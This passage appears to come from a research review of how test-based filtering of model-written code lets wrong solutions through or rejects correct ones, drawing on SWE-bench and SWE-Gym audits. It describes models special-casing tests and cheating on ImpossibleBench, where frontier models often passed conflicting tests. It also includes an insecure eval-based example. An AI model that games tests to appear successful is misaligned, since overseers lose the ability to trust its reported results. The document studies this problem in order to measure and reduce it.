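The table applies the formula to 1,000 candidates and a suite that passes 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. These rates are invented, though the 10% is close to what Ma, Zhang and colleagues measured for a single model-written test.

| Share of candidates that are correct | Correct survivors | Wrong survivors | Share of survivors that are correct |
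|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 760 | 20 | 97% |
| 30% | 285 | 70 | 80% |
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| 2% | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The same suite produces a fairly clean training set on easy tasks and a mostly wrong one on hard tasks, because a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by the same factor regardless of the task's difficulty. The odds before testing are *c* to 1 − *c*, and the factor is *b*/*a*, which is 9.5 here. When 2% of candidates are correct, a pass raises the odds from about 1 to 49 to about 9.5 to 49, which leaves about five wrong survivors for each correct one.

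Passing solutions are therefore least likely to be correct on hard tasks, unless the suites for those tasks are much better at catching wrong solutions. If only 2% of candidates are correct, getting 95% correct among those that pass would require cutting *a*, the share of wrong solutions that pass, from 10% to about 0.1%. Accepting every correct solution while *a* stayed at 10% would raise the correct share of passing solutions only from 16% to 17%. The Codex results on APPS fit this pattern, since passing the example tests was a less reliable sign of passing the full suite on interview problems than on introductory ones. The examples may also have been weaker tests of the harder problems.

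The developer cannot easily identify the affected tasks from the results. A task with 2% correct candidates has a pass rate of 11.7%, while a task the model cannot solve has a pass rate of 10%. With 64 samples of the unsolvable task, about six wrong samples would pass on average. A low pass rate is a warning sign, but it can also occur when the tests are good and the model only occasionally solves a hard task.

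In practice, *a* varies from task to task. Most programs give the same output each time, so a particular wrong solution usually either always passes a suite or always fails it. An average of 10% could mean that each task's suite passes one wrong solution in ten. It could also mean that one task in ten has a mistake that the model always makes and the suite never catches, while the other suites catch everything. In that case, the wrong demonstrations would all come from a few tasks, and reading a couple of passing solutions per task could find many of them.

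A test suite's coverage and correctness limit how good the solutions kept for training can be, however many solutions the developer samples. Gureja and colleagues call this limit the *verification ceiling*.

### What happens when the filter runs again

Repeating the filter with the same tests doesn't remove the wrong solutions that passed the first time. Suppose that 30% of a model's solutions to a task are correct and the suite has the error rates above. The filter changes the mix as follows:

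| Type of solution | Share before filtering | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and passes | 28.5% | 80.3% |
| Wrong but passes | 7.0% | 19.7% |
| Correct but fails | 1.5% | 0% |
| Wrong and fails | 63.0% | 0% |

Filtering raises false positives from 7% to about 20% of the solutions. But passing correct solutions rise by the same factor, so there are still about four of them for each false positive. As the derivation of *q* showed, the filter doesn't change the relative proportions of the solutions that pass.

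A model that learned the filtered distribution exactly would write correct solutions 80.3% of the time, up from 30%, and its pass rate would rise from 35.5% to 100%. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would overestimate the model's correctness by almost 20 percentage points. A second round of filtering would change nothing because every solution would already pass, so further rounds would neither increase nor reduce the share of false positives.

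If only 2% of the initial solutions were correct, then after one round the model would pass the tests every time but be wrong 84% of the time.

Real loops depart from this ideal in ways that can help or hurt. Some cap the number of passing solutions they keep per task. Suppose a model samples 200 solutions to each of two tasks, and 30% of the solutions are correct on one task and 2% on the other. On average, about 71 solutions to the easier task and 23 to the harder one pass, and 64% of all passing solutions are correct. Keeping ten at random from each task lowers this to 48%, because half the data now comes from the harder task. The cap gives hard tasks more weight, as intended, but their passing solutions are also the least likely to be correct.

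The rule for choosing which survivors to keep also matters. Random selection preserves the expected mix within a task. Haluptzok and colleagues kept the shortest solutions, which was safe for their puzzles because every survivor was correct. With ordinary tests, keeping the shortest could favour programs that leave out a special case. For example, the median function that treats odd and even lengths separately is longer than the faulty one-line version.

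Removing duplicates can raise or lower the share of wrong solutions among those that pass. Suppose 57 correct solutions and 14 wrong ones pass. If the correct ones are copies of five different programs, while the wrong ones are all different, removing duplicates leaves five correct solutions and 14 wrong ones. If instead all the wrong ones are copies of one common mistake, only one wrong solution remains.

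Small differences can grow because of how a model learns and samples. In the earlier median example, the filter left the faulty version with a probability of 50% and two correct versions with 37.5% and 12.5%. Sampling at a lower temperature favours the most common outputs. As a rough model, suppose that each later round squares the three probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The faulty version then rises to 62% after one round and 76% after two, even though all three versions pass the tests every time. If a correct version had been the most common, the same process would have favoured it.

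If the developer keeps ten passing solutions at random, the data will lack the version that calls `statistics.median` 26% of the time. What the model learns from one task may also change its answers to another. If a related task has good tests, the model could learn from it to handle even-length lists correctly, which could reduce false positives on the median task without any change to the median tests.

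### When the checker is the whole specification

All these problems arise only when wrong solutions can pass. In the programming puzzles that Haluptzok and colleagues used, the checker defines what counts as correct, so no wrong solution can pass. This makes *a* zero, and the formula gives *P* = 1 for any *c* above zero. A solution that passes after a thousand failures is therefore as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first attempt, and sampling more solutions to hard puzzles doesn't let wrong ones through.

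This guarantee covers only the puzzle as written. In one puzzle that Codex generated, the task was to find a text that reads the same forwards and backwards and contains exactly 4,600 copies each of "Hello", "there" and "you!". The solution is a short function that strings together 4,600 copies of each word and then adds the whole text in reverse.

The solution answers the puzzle correctly because none of the three words appears in the reversed half. But the function accepts any list of words, so a reader could easily mistake it for a general method. For the word "noon", which is the same in reverse, it would return twice as many copies as requested. The checker never ran the function on such a word because the puzzle asked about only three words. If a developer used this solution to teach the general task, the checker would become an ordinary unit test with one input.

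### What functional tests leave out

A functional test compares a program's results with the expected ones. Even a test of every possible input would not measure other qualities that a programmer cares about. Suppose that the task is to calculate the median of a list that a website visitor types in, and a model writes this:

```python
def median_text(s):
    x = eval(s)
    while len(x) > 2:
        x.remove(min(x))
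        x.remove(max(x))
    return sum(x) / len(x)
```

For "[1, 2, 3, 4]" it removes 1 and 4 and returns 2.5, which is correct. It gives the right median for other ordinary lists of numbers too, but it has several faults that these tests would not reveal:

- **Security:** `eval` runs whatever Python expression the text contains, so a visitor could enter one that deletes files instead of a list.
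- **Speed:** the function searches the list again for every number it removes. A list ten times as long takes about a hundred times as long, but a suite of short lists would finish well within any normal time limit.
- **Readability:** the names `s` and `x` explain nothing, and another programmer would have to work out why removing the extremes gives the median. A misleading comment would pass just as easily, because Python ignores comments.
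- **Intent:** the user may have wanted something else. If the list contains household incomes with zeros for missing answers, the user probably wants the median of the real answers. A test that includes the zeros would reject the more useful program.

A developer can test some of these qualities by adding cases with hostile inputs or very long lists. Readability and intent are harder to check against an expected output. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on the whole text of the solution, so the model learns this function's call to `eval` along with the correct arithmetic.

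## How wrong solutions pass, and how often

Test suites for real software miss inputs, like the two tests of the faulty median function, but the missing input is often harder to guess. Wrong code can also pass when a test contains the same mistake, or when the fault is in something the suite doesn't measure. Estimates of the share of passing solutions that are wrong range from under 2% to more than a quarter, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers looked for errors.

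### An input that nobody tried

Django is a Python framework for building websites. One GitHub issue asked its developers to change how Django starts the command-line program for PostgreSQL, a database. The new code had to hand over the password in an environment variable, and Python accepts only text there. The reference solution therefore converts the password to text. Several coding agents submitted a *patch* (a set of changes to a project's files) that does not:

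```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # reference solution
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # a patch that passed
```

Both lines work for the password "secret", and the original test used only text. If the password in the settings is the number 12345, the second line causes a crash. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 patches with this omission that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

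They also examined 100 patches that had passed the original tests but failed stronger ones. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handle the main case but miss others. Type mismatches like the one in Django accounted for only 7, and errors at the boundary of a range for 6. Most of these patches therefore had a more serious fault than mishandling an unusual value.

### Small tests and slow programs

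Suppose a contest problem is to decide whether any two numbers in a list add up to a target, and lists can have up to 200,000 numbers. A program that tries every pair makes about 500,000 additions for a list of 1,000 numbers, which takes a fraction of a second. For the longest allowed list it makes 20 billion, which takes far longer than any normal time limit, but the program still passes if the tests contain only short lists.

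Other programs give wrong answers on large inputs. A C++ program that keeps a running total in a 32-bit integer is correct until the total exceeds 2,147,483,647, after which it usually prints a wrong answer. Tests with small totals miss this fault, but a test that adds three inputs of one billion each is enough to expose it.

*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *slow positives* for inefficient solutions that pass the tests. About 4,000 of the contest problems in its collection had five tests or fewer. Input size matters as well as the number of tests. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, the original CodeContests tests took an average of 0.088 seconds to run, and 99% finished within 0.463 seconds. A program ten times slower than usual would still finish the average test in under a second.

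The same paper compares the running times of correct human solutions to check whether the tests could distinguish fast programs from slow ones. On the original tests, these times differed clearly for at most 3.8% of problems. Tests with larger inputs raised the share to 48.2%.

### A mistake in both the solution and the test

When one model writes both the solution and the tests, the same misreading of the task can appear in both, as with the model that gave 3 as the expected median of [1, 2, 3, 4]. More tests from that model would probably not help, because they would repeat the misreading.

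Kimi-Dev, Moonshot AI's coding model, also writes both solutions and tests. For each issue in SWE-bench Verified, Yang and colleagues had it produce 40 patches and 40 tests, then chose the patch that did best on those tests. This resolved 60.4% of the issues, compared with 48.0% for a single patch and a single test. Choosing among the same patches with the benchmark's own tests would have resolved more. Part of the shortfall may come from patches and tests that share a misreading of the issue, although weak tests would have the same effect.

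In training, Yang and colleagues rewarded a test only if it failed on the original code and passed once they applied the human fix. A test based on the model's own misreading should rarely meet that condition. But a test can meet it without being thorough, and they saw occasional false positives from tests that covered too little of the reported bug.

### A fix that breaks something else

A patch to a large project can solve the reported problem and damage code that no test reaches. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, give an example from pandas, a Python library for tables of data. The task, pandas-50796, is part of SWE-Gym, the collection of repository tasks described earlier. One patch passed every test but ignored an argument called `into`, with which a caller chooses the type of dictionary that pandas returns. In simplified, invented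 code, the fault looks like this:

```python
def to_dict(self, into=dict):
    return {key: value for key, value in self.items()}
```

A call that leaves out `into` correctly returns an ordinary dictionary, but a call that asks for an `OrderedDict`, a type with extra operations for reordering its entries, also returns an ordinary dictionary. Later code that needs those operations then fails. Five of the six distinct patches that passed this task were false positives.

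Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a similar case from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with ordinary coordinates failed with an error that wrongly described them as imaginary. The reference solution corrected the check for imaginary numbers. An agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the reported error but also let SymPy accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

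Sometimes a wrong solution passes because a test that would catch it exists but nobody runs it. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human programmer changed along with the fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the available test files in each repository, 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests failed.

### Special-casing

Special-casing means writing code that gives the tested answers without solving the general task. For example, a median function could check whether its input is [3, 1, 2] or [5] and return the stored answer, 2 or 5. It would pass the tests that use those two lists but be useless for any other list.

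*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how readily models exploit tests. Its tests conflict with the task instructions, so a solution that follows the instructions cannot pass, and every pass is evidence of cheating. Frontier models often passed, and stronger models generally did so more often.

These results don't give a false positive rate for training data, because the benchmark rules out honest passes by design. A model also has to know or guess the tests before it can special-case them. SWE-Gym, for example, shows an agent the issue but not the tests. The risk is higher when a filter reuses the examples in a problem statement as tests, since the model has read the inputs and the answers. It is also higher in pipelines like UnitCoder, where the model sees the error messages from failed tests.

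### Code that works but is insecure

Suppose that a program has to record each message it receives on a new line of a log file. A model writes:

```python
log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

A functional test that sends "hello" and checks for the right line in the log file will pass whether or not the code removes line breaks from messages. Removing them prevents log injection, an attack in which an outsider adds false records by sending a message that contains a line break followed by text that looks like another log entry.

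In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) measured how often models write code of this kind, using CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks in five programming languages. Each task involves an operation that is easy to implement insecurely, but the prompt never mentions security. One set of tests checks whether the function works, and another runs it on an input designed to trigger the security flaw. They took 100 solutions per task from each of 32 models, 380,800 programs in total.

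Among the newest flagship models from seven developers, the share of all samples that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). A functional filter would remove the samples that didn't work, which raises the insecure share of those that remain. Since 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's samples worked, about 30% of those that passed the functional tests were insecure.

Newer models generally did better. For OpenAI's flagship models, the share fell from 30% with GPT-4o to 13%. For Google's models it hardly changed, because they improved about as much at writing working code as at writing secure code. Almost every working sample was still vulnerable to log injection, whichever model wrote it.

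The share of insecure samples also depended heavily on the language and its libraries. In one group of tasks, which involved loading data from an untrusted source, 80% of the working Python samples were insecure, mostly because they used an unsafe loader that the prompt had already imported. None of the working JavaScript samples were insecure in this group, where the language's standard loader for the same format is safe by default. Both safe and unsafe versions would pass functional tests, so execution filtering would leave the insecure share of Python samples roughly unchanged.

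CWEval's tasks all contain a security trap, so the rates would be lower for ordinary functions, such as one that computes a median. They may be higher for larger programs. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite BaxBench, a benchmark for writing complete server applications, in which attacks succeed against about half of the applications that pass the functional tests.

Methods that don't run the code can give very different figures for the same code. Santos de Moura and colleagues mention a study of code written by GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in which automated analysis found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and manual review found it in 74%.

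### The audit of SWE-Gym

Most research on false positives concerns benchmarks, but Zhang and colleagues measured them in a collection that developers use for training. They first removed or rewrote SWE-Gym tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes, then studied 512 of the remaining tasks in four steps:

1. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, attempted each task eight times. This produced 1,854 distinct patches that passed, spread over 432 tasks.
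2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each labelled every patch as correct, incorrect or uncertain. They saw the issue and the relevant code, but not the tests or the reference solution.
3. A model that labelled a patch incorrect also wrote *counterexamples*, short scripts meant to expose the fault.
4. Zhang and colleagues ran each script on the original code, on the reference solution and on the patch. A script confirmed the fault if the first two gave the same output and the patch gave a different one.

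A patch counted as a false positive only if both models labelled it incorrect and a script confirmed the fault. For the pandas patch, a script could request an `OrderedDict`. The original code and the reference solution would return one, while the patch would return an ordinary dictionary.

| Verdict | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|
| False positive: both models say incorrect, and a script confirms it | 26.1% |
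| Undetermined: both models say incorrect, but no script confirms it | 9.3% |
| Undetermined: the models disagree, or at least one is uncertain | 28.0% |
| Both models say correct | 36.6% |

The undetermined patches add up to 37.3%, so how a developer treats them matters a lot. The two models often disagreed. Claude labelled 38% of all patches incorrect and GPT 59%, and Cohen's kappa between them was 0.50.

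The rule also misses incomplete fixes. Suppose an issue reports that a median function crashes on empty input, and a patch handles an empty list but still crashes on an empty tuple. The original code also crashes on the tuple, while the reference solution handles it. Because the original and the reference differ, a script that tests the tuple doesn't qualify. The 26.1% therefore covers only patches that break something that used to work.

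On the other hand, some of the confirmed false positives may be acceptable patches. Two researchers each checked 15 of them without seeing the verdicts. One judged 10 to be incorrect, and the other 12. If those proportions held for all the confirmed cases, the rate would fall to between 17% and 21%. The researchers also checked 15 patches that both models had labelled correct, and each judged one to be wrong. The samples are small, so the adjusted rate is only a rough estimate.

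More than half of the tasks with a passing patch (224 of 432) had at least one false positive. Reading a couple of solutions per task would therefore clean up this dataset much less effectively than if a few test suites had produced all the false positives.

False positives also occurred on easier tasks. Zhang and colleagues grouped tasks by how many of the eight attempts passed, and false positives made up 19 to 36% of the passing patches in every group. If every test suite were equally lenient, that share should rise steeply as tasks get harder. One likely reason it didn't is that the number of passes is a poor measure of difficulty, since a task with lenient tests looks easy when wrong patches pass too.

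Zhang and colleagues later used the same tasks for reinforcement learning and randomly sampled 300 passing patches from two of the training runs. By the same rule, 29% were false positives, which is similar to the earlier figure.

Pan and colleagues used 491 successful SWE-Gym runs as demonstrations. If 26.1% of those also ended in a wrong patch, about 128 of them trained the model on a faulty fix. The true number could be quite different, because other models produced those runs and the tasks had not gone through the audit.

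### Estimates from benchmarks

Benchmarks provide more evidence because researchers can retest passing solutions from many models. Yu and colleagues gathered 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed when the researchers added tests written by GPT-5. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

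New tests can be too strict as well as too weak. Yu and colleagues inspected theirs by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference solution. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Without any of the rejections on those 53 tasks, the new tests would still have rejected 15.2% of the patches.

Wang and colleagues instead asked a language model for tests on which an agent's patch and the reference solution behaved differently. Across three agents, they found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. Different behaviour is not always wrong, so they reviewed 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From this they estimated that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. They counted only clear errors, and a vague issue often allows more than one reasonable fix.

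An earlier study, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), examined an agent built on GPT-4 and found that 12.5% of its passing fixes on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect and another 9.8% were incomplete. A broader category of suspicious fixes reached 55%, apparently because it included fixes for issues that revealed the solution. A leaked solution makes a benchmark score less meaningful without making the code wrong.

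Concerns about weak tests predate coding agents. Ye and colleagues cite DeepMind's 2022 paper on AlphaCode, a model for programming contests, when they say that too few tests cause high false positive rates. EvalPlus, the 2023 project behind HumanEval Plus, showed the same weakness in tests for short Python functions. According to Yu and colleagues, it added 80 times as many tests.

The lowest estimate comes from *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), in which models repair programs with deliberately inserted bugs. Of 216 repairs that passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, 4 (1.85%) failed on the official judge of LeetCode, an interview practice site. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

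### Why the rates differ

The table lists the main estimates. Each gives the share of passing solutions that the researchers counted as wrong.

| Source | Passing solutions | How they looked for errors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | repairs of contest programs | LeetCode's official judge | 1.85% |
| Wang and colleagues | patches by three agents | existing tests that SWE-bench doesn't run | 7.8% |
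| Wang and colleagues | patches by three agents | tests that show different behaviour, then close reading of a sample | about 11% |
| Yu and colleagues | patches by 30 agents | new tests by a language model | 19.8% |
| *SWE-Bench+* | patches by one agent | labels of incorrect or incomplete | 22.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | patches by a 9-billion-parameter model | two models and a confirmed counterexample | 26.1% |

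Part of the difference comes from how completely the task defines a correct answer. A contest problem gives the rules for every input, so it is usually clear whether an answer is right. A GitHub issue often describes only what went wrong for one user. The issue in the Django example, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. A reviewer who reads it strictly could accept the 25 patches, while one who expects them to match the reference solution would reject them all. Some of the error rate for repository tasks therefore depends on the reviewer's judgement, and stronger models or more tests won't change that.

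Contest organisers also try to catch every wrong program, while a developer who has just fixed a bug mainly wants to confirm that the fix works. Yu and colleagues see this difference in purpose as the main reason SWE-bench accepts so many wrong patches. When a model writes the tests without a reference solution, the rate may be higher still. In the human study of model-written tests, an estimated 43% of the solutions that passed would have failed the experts' tests.

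Even with identical tests, a smaller share of the solutions that pass will be wrong if a smaller share of the candidates were wrong to begin with. In the repair study, each program was correct except for a few inserted bugs, so a model had a working design to start from. Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, had to find the relevant code in a large repository and write the fix itself.

Harder tasks need stricter tests but do not seem to have them. Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the top agent scored 46%. The additional tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

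The method of looking for errors may affect the measured error rate more than anything else. UTBoost, an earlier project that also added model-written tests to SWE-bench, rejected 105 of the 11,041 patches in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, or less than 1%. The newer tests rejected 19.8% of the same patches. A low rejection rate can mean that the solutions are good or that the second round of tests is nearly as weak as the first.

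Some studies instead measure the share of wrong solutions that pass. Ye and colleagues, for instance, generated tests that caught 93% of a set of known wrong solutions, so 7% passed. That 7% can't be compared directly with the 26.1% from SWE-Gym, which is the share of passing patches that are wrong and so also depends on how many candidates were correct.

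## What the filter removes, and whether the trained model improves

The filter also removes correct solutions that the tests wrongly reject. These false negatives occur mostly on hard tasks, and losing them partly explains why experiments have had mixed results on whether execution filtering produces a better model.

### Correct fixes that fail the tests

Zhang and colleagues searched SWE-Gym for both wrong patches that passed the tests and correct ones that failed (false negatives). To find the false negatives, they had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each condition in the fail-to-pass tests and flag those that a correct fix might not meet. A coding agent then wrote a fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference solution on the flagged point, and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed if this fix failed the tests but the models judged that it followed a reasonable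 reading of the issue.

By this rule, 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks they judged (55%) had a test that rejects a correct fix. Both models upheld the verdict for 963 (48%). About half of the verdicts involved behaviour that the issue did not request, and about a fifth each involved interfaces that the issue left unspecified, exact strings and arbitrary design choices.

The verdicts depend on a model's judgment of what is reasonable, but two other checks support them. Two of the researchers examined 45 flagged conditions without seeing the verdicts, and in 33 cases both found that neither the issue nor the repository settled the point. The team also repaired 184 tasks, nearly always by adding the missing requirement to the issue. Qwen3.5-9B then passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts at each repaired task, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task from Moto, a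 library that simulates Amazon's cloud services, adding one sentence raised its passes from zero to seven.

False negatives were much more common on tasks that looked hard. In a training sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that the model never solved in eight attempts were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human labels from a separate project showed a similar contrast, 61% against 21%. When no solution passed in this sample, the usual cause was faulty tests rather than a weak model. This gives some support to Chen and colleagues' rule for Codex-S, which dropped every problem that Codex-12B failed 100 times.

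OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a similar audit of a benchmark. The audit covered 138 tasks, 27.6% of the total, that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the task description never mentioned. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

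One of the implementation details comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asks for type hints to appear in the diagrams that Pylint draws, but the tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the human programmer created. A solution that does the same work under another name fails with an import error before any test checks a diagram. In a task from SymPy, the human fix resolved three issues with one function. The tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

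The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed. These tasks had also passed an earlier screening in which three experts checked each of 1,699 candidates, so human review evidently misses many tests that are too strict.

SWE-bench Pro has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The engineers who reviewed the benchmark judged 34.1% of the tasks broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, they gave the main fault as low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass. The remaining broken tasks, roughly a quarter of the benchmark, have faults that can make a correct solution fail.

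### Solutions that pass from memory

A few solutions may still pass a test that requires an unguessable detail. One pandas task in SWE-Gym is to add a warning when users pass JSON text directly to a function, but the task doesn't specify the wording. The test requires the exact sentence that the pandas developers later wrote. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the developers' sentence, and four others failed only because their wording was different.

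The model may have seen the later version of pandas during pretraining. OpenAI found clearer evidence of such exposure in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One task's tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of Django had added this parameter.

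An execution filter would keep the two pandas attempts that contain the official sentence and drop the other four. The two it keeps are correct, so they do less harm than false positives. But they contain wording that the prompt doesn't explain, and a student model trained on many such pairs may learn to supply details from memory or invent them.

Many correct attempts can be lost this way. Zhang and colleagues took 20 flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, switched off the flagged conditions, and reran the tests on failed attempts. 30% of those attempts passed.

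To see how false negatives affect a trained model, they used reinforcement learning on two sets of 512 tasks matched for difficulty, one of original SWE-Gym tasks and one of audited tasks. Over three runs each, the audited set produced scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. In a third set, they replaced the original tasks that the model never solved with others that it sometimes solved. On average, this set did no better than the original one.

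The third result fits how this kind of training works. If every attempt at a task fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so removing the task changes little. The same is true of rejection sampling, because a task with no passing attempts adds no demonstrations. Flawed tasks affect the model only when some attempts pass. The audited set also had more hard tasks that the model could solve, and Zhang and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

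Supervised fine-tuning is probably less sensitive to each false negative than the reinforcement learning in this experiment. A filter only leaves the correct fix out of the data, whereas the reinforcement learning also makes the model less likely to produce it.

### Losing the hard tasks

False negatives would do little harm if they removed correct solutions evenly. They are likely to remove more from hard tasks when a model writes the tests, because it will more often get the expected outputs wrong. Suppose that each test rejects a correct solution 5% of the time on easy tasks and 30% of the time on hard ones, independently of the other tests:

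| Tests that a solution must pass | Correct solutions kept, easy tasks | Correct solutions kept, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% |
| 2 | 90% | 49% |
| 4 | 81% | 24% |

With one test, the filter keeps about three correct hard solutions for every four easy ones, if it starts with equal numbers. With four tests, it keeps fewer than one for every three. (The rates are invented.)

To measure the effect on real training data, Gureja and colleagues fine-tuned Command 7B, a base model from Cohere, on 70,000 synthetic samples that had passed one, two, three or four model-written tests. Each run also included 70,000 contest solutions from public collections and a small share of data unrelated to code. They averaged the results over three training runs and six benchmarks.

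Requiring two tests instead of one raised pass@1 by 3 points, but requiring more than two made the model worse. Every run used the same number of samples, so a shortage of data cannot explain the decline. Stricter filtering removed a larger share of the problems that another model rated as hard.

Gureja and colleagues then varied the difficulty of the synthetic data, comparing two versions that each had 40% medium problems. One version had 40% hard and 20% easy problems, and the other had 20% hard and 40% easy. The harder mix did better by 6 points, although the solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests. In these experiments, moving a fifth of the data from easy to hard problems mattered more than adding a second test.

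The difficulty ratings came from a model that was given both the problem and the solution, so a long or awkward solution may have made an ordinary problem look hard. The ratings still predicted which data would train the better model.

### Passing, failing and unfiltered solutions

In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written for CodeContests problems. Each sample contained a long passage of reasoning followed by a program. They trained one model on all the samples, one on those that passed the tests, and one on an equal number that failed.

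| Training data | Samples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Passing solutions | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Failing solutions | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

Filtering lowered the trained model's score on LiveCodeBench by 7.1 points, and the failing solutions were better training data than the passing ones. On CodeContests, the difference between the two almost disappeared. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing solutions covered harder problems. For the finished dataset, they prioritized a wide range of problems over correct solutions and did not filter by execution.

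Ahmad and colleagues ran a similar comparison for *OpenCodeInstruct*, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 500,000 samples at a time. MBPP Plus adds tests to MBPP, as HumanEval Plus does to HumanEval.

| How they chose the samples | HumanEval | HumanEval Plus | MBPP | MBPP Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 82.9 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 70.1 |
| Failed every test | 80.0 | 75.3 | 80.1 | 69.8 |
| Passed every test | 83.1 | 78.4 | 81.4 | 70.4 |
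| Top rating from a model that read the solution | 84.8 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 71.4 |

Training on passing solutions beat training on failing ones by up to 3.1 points, but beat training on a random selection by only 0.2 to 0.6. That gain over random selection is less than one of HumanEval's 164 problems. The random samples already passed 72.4% of their tests on average, so the filter had less to improve. The tests were also unreliable, because the same model wrote both the tests and the solutions. Samples with the top rating passed only 77.4% of their tests, yet training on them produced the best model.

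Gureja and colleagues cite a third comparison, by Guha and colleagues, who built the open dataset OpenThoughts3 in 2025. Filtering with model-written tests brought no improvement there either.

Filtering did better when Gureja and colleagues kept the problems the same. For each of about 41,000 problems, they took one passing and one failing solution, then trained one model on the passing solutions and another on the failing ones. The model trained on passing solutions scored 3 points higher on pass@1. The labels were loose, since the "passing" solutions passed 85% of their tests on average and the "failing" ones passed 5%. The comparison also excludes problems for which the teacher model could not write both kinds of solution, including many of the hardest problems. Ordinary unfiltered data already contains many correct solutions, so filtering it would probably raise the score by less than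 3 points.

In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) tested a filter on a model's own output. Their method, DRY-SFT, aims to make a model's answers more varied. The model writes five solutions to each problem in sequence, is told to use a new approach each time, and is then trained on each solution as if it had written that one first. The standard version keeps every solution, right or wrong. For comparison, they also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on only the solutions that passed the unit tests, and tested both versions on problems outside the training set. The third benchmark, DS-1000, consists of data science tasks.

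| Benchmark | Share of solutions kept | Change in pass@1 from filtering | Change in pass@100 from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Plus | 67% | +1.1 points | +0.1 points |
| MBPP Plus | 62% | +2.0 points | −0.6 points |
| DS-1000 | 28% | +1.6 points | +3.2 points |

The filter improved pass@1 on all three benchmarks, even though Fithian and colleagues did not replace the discarded solutions. On HumanEval Plus and MBPP Plus, the changes in pass@100 were within the margin of error. The researchers trained each version of the model only once, so another run might give somewhat different results.

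A filter can raise pass@1 and hardly affect pass@100. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is already 99.4%. Raising the 5% to 6% adds one percentage point to pass@1 but only 0.4 points to pass@100. To raise pass@100 much, training has to help with problems that the model almost never solves, and a filter keeps the fewest solutions for those problems.

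### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what changed besides the correctness of the training solutions. The table shows how well models did after training on passing solutions, compared with the alternative in the first column.

| Comparison | Same problems in both sets? | Same amount of data? | Who wrote the solutions | Effect of passing solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues, *OpenCodeReasoning*: all solutions | no | no, about a third | a much stronger model | −7.1 points |
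| Ahmad and colleagues, *OpenCodeReasoning*: failing solutions | no | yes | a much stronger model | −5.3 points |
| Ahmad and colleagues, *OpenCodeInstruct*: random selection | no | yes | a larger model | +0.2 to +0.6 points |
| Gureja and colleagues: failing solutions | yes | yes | a stronger model | +3 points |
| Fithian and colleagues: all solutions | some lost | no, 28 to 67% | the model itself | +1.1 to +2.0 points |

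Only one row holds both the problems and the amount of data constant, and in that row training on correct solutions gave better results. In the earlier puzzle experiment by Haluptzok and colleagues, checking also helped when the amount of data was the same, although the checked set had shorter puzzles.

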